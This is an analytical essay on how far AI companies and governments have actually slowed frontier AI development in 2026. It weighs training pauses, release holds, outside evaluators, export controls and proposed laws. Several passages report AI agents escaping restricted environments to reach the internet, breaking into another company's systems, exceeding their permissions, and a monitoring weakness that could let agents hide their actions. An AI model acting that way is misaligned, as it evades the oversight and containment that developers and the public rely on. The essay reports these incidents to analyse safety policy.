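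Anthropic gave up more by holding back Mythos. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. It still limits Mythos itself to organisations it has vetted. These dates come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article with a useful chronology.

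For four months, Anthropic gave up the revenue it could have earned by selling its best model, Mythos, to the public. It would have accepted part of that loss anyway, because selling a tool for breaking into widely used software would probably have led to lawsuits and angered governments. Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on sale, but only Anthropic knows whether it could have sold the model in February. The precaution also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

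The hold probably did little to slow Anthropic's research, because a company can use a model for research without selling it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI's safety chief described the problem as finding a balance, so that a model keeps to its task but does not become negligent as soon as it meets an obstacle, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). An agent that exceeds its permissions endangers the public, but it is also a defective product, and few businesses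 would give it access to their files. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched at the start of September, so it lost only the extra revenue the newer version would have earned, minus the cost of any damage that version would have done.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Restricting access costs a company less than withholding a model, because it can still sell to the customers it admits.

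On 30 November Anthropic added a general hold on new frontier releases until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days after its previous launch, Opus 5.5. If its next model would not have been ready until late December, after a similar gap, Anthropic would give up nothing by holding releases until then.

Freedom Bunker reports that people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that both companies had models far more capable than anything on sale and too dangerous to release. If these anonymous accounts are accurate, the companies are forgoing more revenue than is publicly known.

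### Delays in training

Delaying training slows AI more directly, because a company can't use a model it hasn't trained. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued so that OpenAI could study how its models behaved and test its safeguards.

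OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it would end, The Insider reports. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* that the largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. So the pause delayed work on OpenAI's most capable models, but can't have delayed that launch by more than a few weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Stopping internal inference is a sacrifice for a company that relies on AI to do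 AI research, because its engineers can't use its best models and work on the next one is delayed. The pause may not have covered pretraining, which OpenAI didn't list among the activities it had resumed.

During those 11 days OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in the widely used data compression program Brotli, that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It announced all this on 23 October, more than three weeks after restarting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

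OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is plausible, but the company has published no figure. It is harder to judge how far the pause was voluntary. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company in July, and one of its models had since got onto the internet without permission. Another incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to stop, so a company that cared only about profit might also have paused for 11 days.

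Anthropic's delay is longer, at least six weeks, and moves the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the decision proactive and denied that any security incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted it.

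Anthropic first disclosed the delay a month earlier, in its prospectus. It wrote that it had postponed pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In November Amodei added a second reason, which was to improve the model's alignment, or make it behave as its developers intend. Better protection against theft helps the public, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. But it also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset, so some of the delay would have made sense even for a company that had no fear of AI.

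Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is more than a quarter of the 48 days between Anthropic's last two launches, but the company's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. They lose only the new model's advantage over the old one for two weeks, which is a small loss if models improve gradually and a large one if the new model is a breakthrough.

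### What the delays cost

WPXI reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their models are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of China's. The table compares each training delay with leads of three and six months.

| Delay | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
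| OpenAI, announced in August | 2 weeks | 15% | 8% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 12% | 6% |
| Anthropic, November to January | at least 6 weeks | at least 46% | at least 23% |

These shares probably overstate how much progress the companies lost. OpenAI stopped only some of its training in August. Anthropic can spend the six weeks improving its existing models, preparing data and testing better training methods, so it might finish its next model less than six weeks late. It can also use the idle chips to serve customers. Anthropic's six weeks had only just begun when Amodei described them, whereas OpenAI's two pauses were already over.

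The money involved is harder to estimate, but a rough ceiling can be calculated for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If all this growth came from new models, and a six-week delay in pretraining eventually delayed revenue growth by six weeks, revenue would then be about 16% lower than otherwise until the company caught up. At the third-quarter level, that is $2.7 billion a quarter. The actual loss is probably much lower, because revenue also grows when customers find more uses for models they already have.

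A loss of $2.7 billion is small for Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November and, according to Mowshowitz, already had $131 billion on hand. It can easily afford to wait six weeks. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and a pause of several years would leave it owing far more than it has, with no new models to sell. The short delays are therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a long one.

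Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical employees from making models more capable to working on alignment and security, with more than 100 to follow, Freedom Bunker reports. If the transfers are permanent, they could slow capabilities for longer than a six-week delay would. But managers can move people back without telling anyone, and some of the security work would be worthwhile commercially even if nobody thought AI could cause a catastrophe. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

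Anthropic's prospectus is one of the better sources on this subject, because a company that misleads its investors risks being sued. In it, Anthropic warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The warning appears among 93 pages of risks in a 335-page filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, because a risk they have disclosed is harder to sue over. The filing is therefore good evidence that the delay was real and that Anthropic's lawyers considered the cost worth mentioning, but not that anyone expected the cost to be large.

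Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, and closed at $106.45, WPXI reports. They had sold for $83 in the public offering. The rise is weak evidence that the delay cost shareholders nothing or that they welcomed it, because some funds had to buy the shares that day regardless. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, and funds that copy those indexes had to follow. It puts the rise that morning at about 7%, so more than half of the gain came later in the day, as one would expect if index funds were responsible for much of it.

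Even without the index funds, the share price would be a poor measure of the delay's cost. The delay had been public since 26 October, before the shares began trading, so the price should already have reflected any loss investors expected from it. On 30 November, investors learned a few more details, along with a proposal for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

### The companies that kept going

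A delay hurts a company more if its competitors don't delay too. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", one of the two developments that Amodei gave as reasons for slowing down. Google has nevertheless released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October. The latest was Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker.

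Google may still have slowed some of its work. A company can postpone a training run without announcing it, and Google did restrict Argon at first. But an unannounced pause can't serve as evidence that a company is willing to slow down, and it gives competitors no reason to pause in return. OpenAI complains that it often makes "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Companies in China released the weights of a new flagship model nearly every month of 2026.

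Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models too. On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." That fairly describes what Amodei had written. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and asks for enough time to align models and for outsiders to confirm that they are safe.

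Pacing therefore has to be judged by whether a company's models improve more slowly than they otherwise could have, not by whether launches continue. The best outside evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. METR finished its visit at the end of October, before the pretraining delay and the 14-day rule could have had any effect, so those measures might still slow the company. By the end of November, though, no outsider had measured a slowdown at any frontier company.

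### Whether the delays are marketing

Tech Trenches presents the most detailed case for dismissing Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining start in January, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities research, which is forbidden during the wait, and what counts as safety research, which is allowed. The newsletter also points out that Anthropic described the delay as a business risk before it sold its shares and as leadership on safety afterwards.

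Another critic, posting on X, suggested that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule by six weeks and called the delay "heroic moral restraint". The prospectus makes this less likely. Anthropic told investors in October that it had chosen to delay the run to protect its weights. If the cause had been an engineering problem, the company would have misled people who were about to invest $81.3 billion, with little to gain. For this reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something.

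The charge that safety announcements coincide with launches and fundraising is weaker. Anthropic announced or released models in April, June, September and November 2026. It also filed confidentially to sell shares in June and published its prospectus in October, and its shares began trading in November. A safety announcement on almost any date between April and November would have fallen near one of these events. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't prove anyone timed the announcements to coincide with them.

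Doubts about OpenAI's motives go back to its first pause. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that cynics might see the slowdown as a way to rein in spending before a share sale, or as a sign that the companies had run out of computing power. He also thinks the companies may really not like what they are seeing at the frontier. A chip shortage might explain why OpenAI put its largest run on hold, but not why it spent the September pause trying to break out of its own systems and fixing what it found.

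The companies reply that they have made sacrifices to be cautious. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, partly agrees. He thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing and at other times does things that are "deeply disappointing". He also found that the company's prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic thus emphasises its sacrifices to the public but minimises them to investors. It has not told either audience how much time or money it would give up before changing its mind.

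The delays are probably real, and probably motivated by both safety and self-interest. Outside evaluators were supposed to help check the dates and the standard for restarting, but both remain unchecked.

### Letting outsiders look

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development. Anthropic already published reports on its models that ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out this passage.

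Evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of its own risk teams, and they could talk directly to employees. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Infobae notes that this arrangement lets others verify what Anthropic does but does not slow it down. Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

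By doing this, the companies risk embarrassment and the loss of secrets. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei made his promise. Its researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, with a central estimate of 2. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret.

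Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. This may not have broken the terms, because details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. METR also published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for slower progress, so the company evidently did not suppress every unfavourable finding. But readers can't evaluate the estimate when most of the best evidence is missing, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

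METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on keeping AI under control, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026. In October they reported several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. If the repairs work, the review made OpenAI safer. It also produced public criticism that the company would probably not have written about itself.

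After two and a half months, Mowshowitz considers the promise excellent but says it has "not entirely survived contact with reality". He writes that the companies let evaluators in and do useful things with them, but do not give them the full access an employee has, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. These reasons are believable, but they mean that the companies will accept some bad publicity and so far will not show outsiders everything a trusted employee could see.

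OpenAI voluntarily gave up one secret when its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity figures. These measure how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, in this case a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of the training data. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and recently to around 0.76, when its models began consistently solving long-open mathematics problems. Pachocki would like the industry to agree on a limit based on such a measure, with a safety requirement for going beyond it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

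He acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Unlike a pause, publishing them can't be reversed, though OpenAI probably gives up only a small advantage. Outsiders can't reproduce the scores without the private code, and companies that divide text into pieces differently or train on different data may get scores that are hard to compare. Publishing the figures also doesn't slow OpenAI down.

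Embedded evaluators with a badge and a company computer could check the most important facts about the delays: when Anthropic had scheduled its pretraining run, when the run started, and which research projects used a new model during its first 14 days. Amodei writes that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but Tech Trenches notes that he does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of them. Publishing a record would reveal little that a competitor could use, so intellectual property would be a poor excuse for withholding it.

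## What governments have given up to slow AI

A company that slows down alone can lose customers to a domestic competitor. A government can prevent this by ordering every company on its territory to slow down, and it has inspectors and courts to enforce the order. The drawbacks for the government would include weaker growth and the anger of a rich industry. So far, governments have been much more willing to slow AI in other countries than at home.

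### Chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, at a large cost to American sellers. In May 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told investors it would lose about $8 billion of sales in one quarter because it now needed a licence to export the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia still expected to sell $45 billion that quarter, so the loss was about 15% of what it would otherwise have sold. Its shareholders bore most of this loss, while the government gave up only the tax on the missing profits.

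The Trump administration loosened the controls within months, agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. In December 2025 Trump said the company could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Because the government was willing to lift part of the controls for money, it is hard to see them as a sacrifice for safety.

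The H200 was still the best chip China could buy in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them because China was trying to build its own chip supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, China is accepting slower AI progress for now to become independent of American suppliers, not to make AI safer.

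On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) calls the new rule the administration's most significant effort so far to regulate AI exports. The earlier rules covered shipments of chips, so Chinese companies could rent American chips in data centres abroad. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This limit is strict, since companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

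The rule is public, but enforcing it will be harder. The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows about the data centre's customers, including who ultimately owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Officials may also hesitate to enforce it. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

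The same article says the chip ban is meant to keep America's edge over China, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The controls are therefore weak evidence that the administration fears AI itself. They may even speed up American development, because when chips are scarce, American companies can buy some of the chips that would have gone to China.

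### What Trump has asked of American companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Slowing the industry would have been politically easier than usual that month, because the heads of several leading companies had just said they were willing to go along with it.

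Trump's position had softened only slightly by 19 November, when he addressed the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence", so official US documents now use that phrase even for ordinary chatbots.

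The administration has done a little more than these statements suggest. In August the White House planned to vet frontier models before companies released them widely. At the time, Siegler thought the plan could effectively slow the companies down. But vetting delays only releases, so research could continue. The vetting may not be compulsory, since Democrats in Congress were still drafting bills in November to require independent tests. The government's testing body, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask whether changes in the body's leadership and staff have weakened it.

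On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

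The government gives up almost nothing under the accord. The companies must pay auditors and may have to reveal embarrassing facts, but Anthropic and OpenAI had offered part of this more than two weeks earlier, when they promised to admit outside evaluators. An auditor could make the companies more careful and might eventually confirm whether they had kept a promise to slow down, but none of the accord's reported terms limits training or the speed of AI research.

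### What the new Congress could do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. They plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI, clarify when its makers are liable for harm, and protect consumers from electricity costs caused by data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote. Investors feared that Congress would slow AI development, but they also doubted that the industry's huge spending would pay off, so the fall doesn't measure the expected cost of new laws.

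Some bills would let the government stop AI development itself. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Suspending internal use would matter a great deal because frontier companies increasingly use their newest models for research. However, the commerce secretary works for the president, so he or she would probably not use the power while the president opposed slowing down. The "imminent" standard would also be hard to meet, because even many worried researchers think the danger is several years away.

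The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Frontier models already speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July. The ban might therefore cover systems much weaker than what most researchers mean by superintelligence, depending on how a court applied the criteria.

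Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Lieu's bill is easier to pass because it places little burden on companies until such an incident occurs, but for the same reason it would do little to slow them beforehand.

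Any of these bills would need Republican votes. WilmerHale's provisional count gives Democrats 256 of the 435 seats in the House and 55 of the 100 in the Senate. They would need about five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and at least 12 Republican senators and 34 House Republicans to override a veto by Trump. They could also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that Congress has to pass every year, and vetoing that would hurt the president too.

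National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says many of the proposals may fail before the 2028 elections, and that those on children's online safety and chip export controls are the most likely to pass. Neither would slow frontier development in America much, and export controls would again put the burden on China. But Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, says the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate" and that a crisis could overcome the president's opposition.

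A politician who sponsors a pause that the president will veto gives up very little, because the pause will never take effect and nobody will lose a job over it. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver. Trading another priority for Republican votes on a binding law would be a better sign that Democrats mean this.

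Congress can investigate without the president's consent. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. In January they will gain the power to issue subpoenas. They are also considering ending a tax break that lets companies deduct much of the cost of new equipment immediately. Ending it would make data centres more expensive and might slow their construction, but it would also raise revenue, so lawmakers could support it even if they did not fear AI.

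### State laws

Lotz notes that states have so far led AI regulation in the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

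The law does not let California stop a training run. If a company's plan says that it will stop at a certain level of danger, the company could break the law by continuing. But the company writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. A requirement like this would have made it easier to notice that Anthropic had weakened its promises, but would not have prevented Anthropic from doing so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

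New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November 2026, according to WXXI News and the legal site Mondaq. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety plans. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The state can punish a company for failing to report or for making false statements, but it has no general power under the law to halt training.

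National Law Review expects the laws of California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Texas to remain the standard companies must meet. One Illinois rule requires employers to tell applicants and workers when they use AI in hiring or promotion. That rule applies to the AI companies' customers and does not affect how fast anyone trains a model.

States that pass such laws risk losing jobs and tax revenue, because AI companies can move elsewhere. California has the most to lose, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. But writing a safety plan and filing reports takes a few employees a few weeks or months, and companies that already publish hundreds of pages about each model are unlikely to leave a state over this work.

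### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers over frontier models than the American state laws do. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of the most capable models, test the models itself, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate for a year.

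A company that lost access to European customers could keep training the same model in Texas, though it might still spend longer on safety to avoid losing them. The EU would also lose something, because European businesses would have to manage without a tool that their foreign competitors could use. But Europe has very few companies near the frontier, so the EU would give up much less than the United States by slowing frontier development.

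The EU has been more reluctant when its own businesses would bear the cost. It postponed duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The change entered into force on 27 July, the National Law Review reported that month. The technical standards were late, but the Commission also wanted to help European companies compete. The delay hardly affects the pace of frontier AI, because the postponed duties concern how organisations use AI, not how developers train it. But it shows that the EU is willing to delay its own rules when compliance looks expensive.

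Google DeepMind, a frontier AI company, is based in London, but Britain has no law that would slow it. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

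Burnham's plans are modest compared with this warning. He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI, developers disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts check their work. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he has asked the companies to be transparent. He also promised to pass a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out these plans but mentions no bill to restrict frontier developers.

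The government has also budgeted £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This is less than 0.02% of Britain's annual GDP, or about a sixtieth of the 1% that Jones's simulations mostly supported, though those simulations were shaky. Most of these purposes would make sense even for a government that worried only about hackers. Burnham said that AI had apparently helped someone attack the work and pensions ministry the week before.

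*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) describes Burnham as wanting Britain "in the driving seat" on AI regulation. Britain has influence because its AI institute has expertise that other governments lack, and Burnham has offered to share it. He also acknowledges that the world can't wait until the G20 leaders meet in November 2027. He has not proposed making DeepMind pause first, which would risk losing Google's jobs and investment. For now he is asking other countries to agree on principles, which is a much smaller commitment than offering to slow a British company if they slow theirs.

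### China

China has binding rules for AI and enforces them against its own companies. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable customised humanlike agents because of them. The Chinese government is willing to make large companies withdraw products, which the US government has rarely done.

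However, these rules mostly protect political control and vulnerable users. They mainly regulate what companies offer to the public, so a laboratory can train a more capable model and use it internally without breaking them. China's willingness to restrict chatbots is therefore weak evidence that it would restrict research it considers important to national power.

The Chinese response to Amodei's proposal was hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and shut China out of AI governance. He also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to President Xi Jinping but gives no source. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wanted companies in the United States and other democracies to coordinate first, and the United States was already restricting China's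 access to chips. Still, if the Chinese government feared the technology, it could have replied with its own terms for a slowdown.

Xi has instead called for wider access to AI. The Daily Jagran reports that in July he urged countries to use open-source AI and said that its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Sharing models helps poorer countries and builds Chinese influence, but released models can't be recalled, which makes an international limit harder to enforce later.

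### The talks between Washington and Beijing

When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the US and China agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither government's statement mentions slowing AI development. The two texts, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are much alike except for the dialogue's name, which is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American text and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

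Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue would help the two countries prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. He also warned that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The main result he reported afterwards was an agreement that neither country would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

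This agreement could prevent a disaster, and it is broader than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both sides probably give up very little. Few generals want a machine to start a war without their approval, so the two governments would mostly have kept humans involved anyway. Bessent described no inspections and said that the new agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

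The incident channel also requires little. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. By November, California required frontier companies to report such incidents, but the US government had no general requirement. Even if the channel worked, Beijing would only learn that an American agent had escaped, as OpenAI's did in July, and no one would have to stop the work that produced it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

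Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. One concession there might be a limit on AI training that applied to both countries' companies, with a way for each side to check the other's data centres. Both governments still treat their chips and models as advantages to protect.

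### How much governments have slowed development at home

No government is known to have delayed a frontier training run in its own country. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their delays as their own decisions, and the bills that would give the American government its strongest powers to stop development have not become law. China may have slowed its companies by discouraging them from buying American chips, but safety was not the purpose, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the effect.

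The California law has probably had the most direct effect on how American frontier companies work, but any slowing it caused must be small. The law was in force for most of the period in which METR estimates Anthropic's progress doubled in speed, though Anthropic might have sped up slightly more without it. There is no estimate of the effect of New York's law, which has not fully taken effect, or of the EU's enforcement powers, which are only a few months old.

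The threat of regulation may have mattered more than the rules themselves. OpenAI may have paused in September partly because it feared a government order, but outsiders can't separate that fear from the company's other reasons. Local limits on data centres could eventually slow companies too, by restricting the power and buildings they need, but voters passed more than 40 of these measures only in November.

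## The argument that rivals would not stop

When companies and governments explain why they can't slow down, they usually point to somebody else who wouldn't. The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals would continue.
2. They would catch up.
3. Being behind is worse than the danger everyone shares.
4. No reliable agreement to stop together is available.

A company or country that accepts all four premises should keep building AI, however frightened it is. If any premise is false, stopping may make sense.

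The argument that rivals would continue and catch up is plausible for American companies. The leaders are usually only a few months apart, so a company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its place, along with much of the revenue that pays for its computing power. The claim that no agreement is available is weaker, because the US government could order all of them to slow down at once, and several of their chief executives said in September 2026 that they supported a slower pace. But the US government can't give orders to companies in China, so the companies' argument depends on the argument that rival countries would not stop.

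### Whether China would carry on

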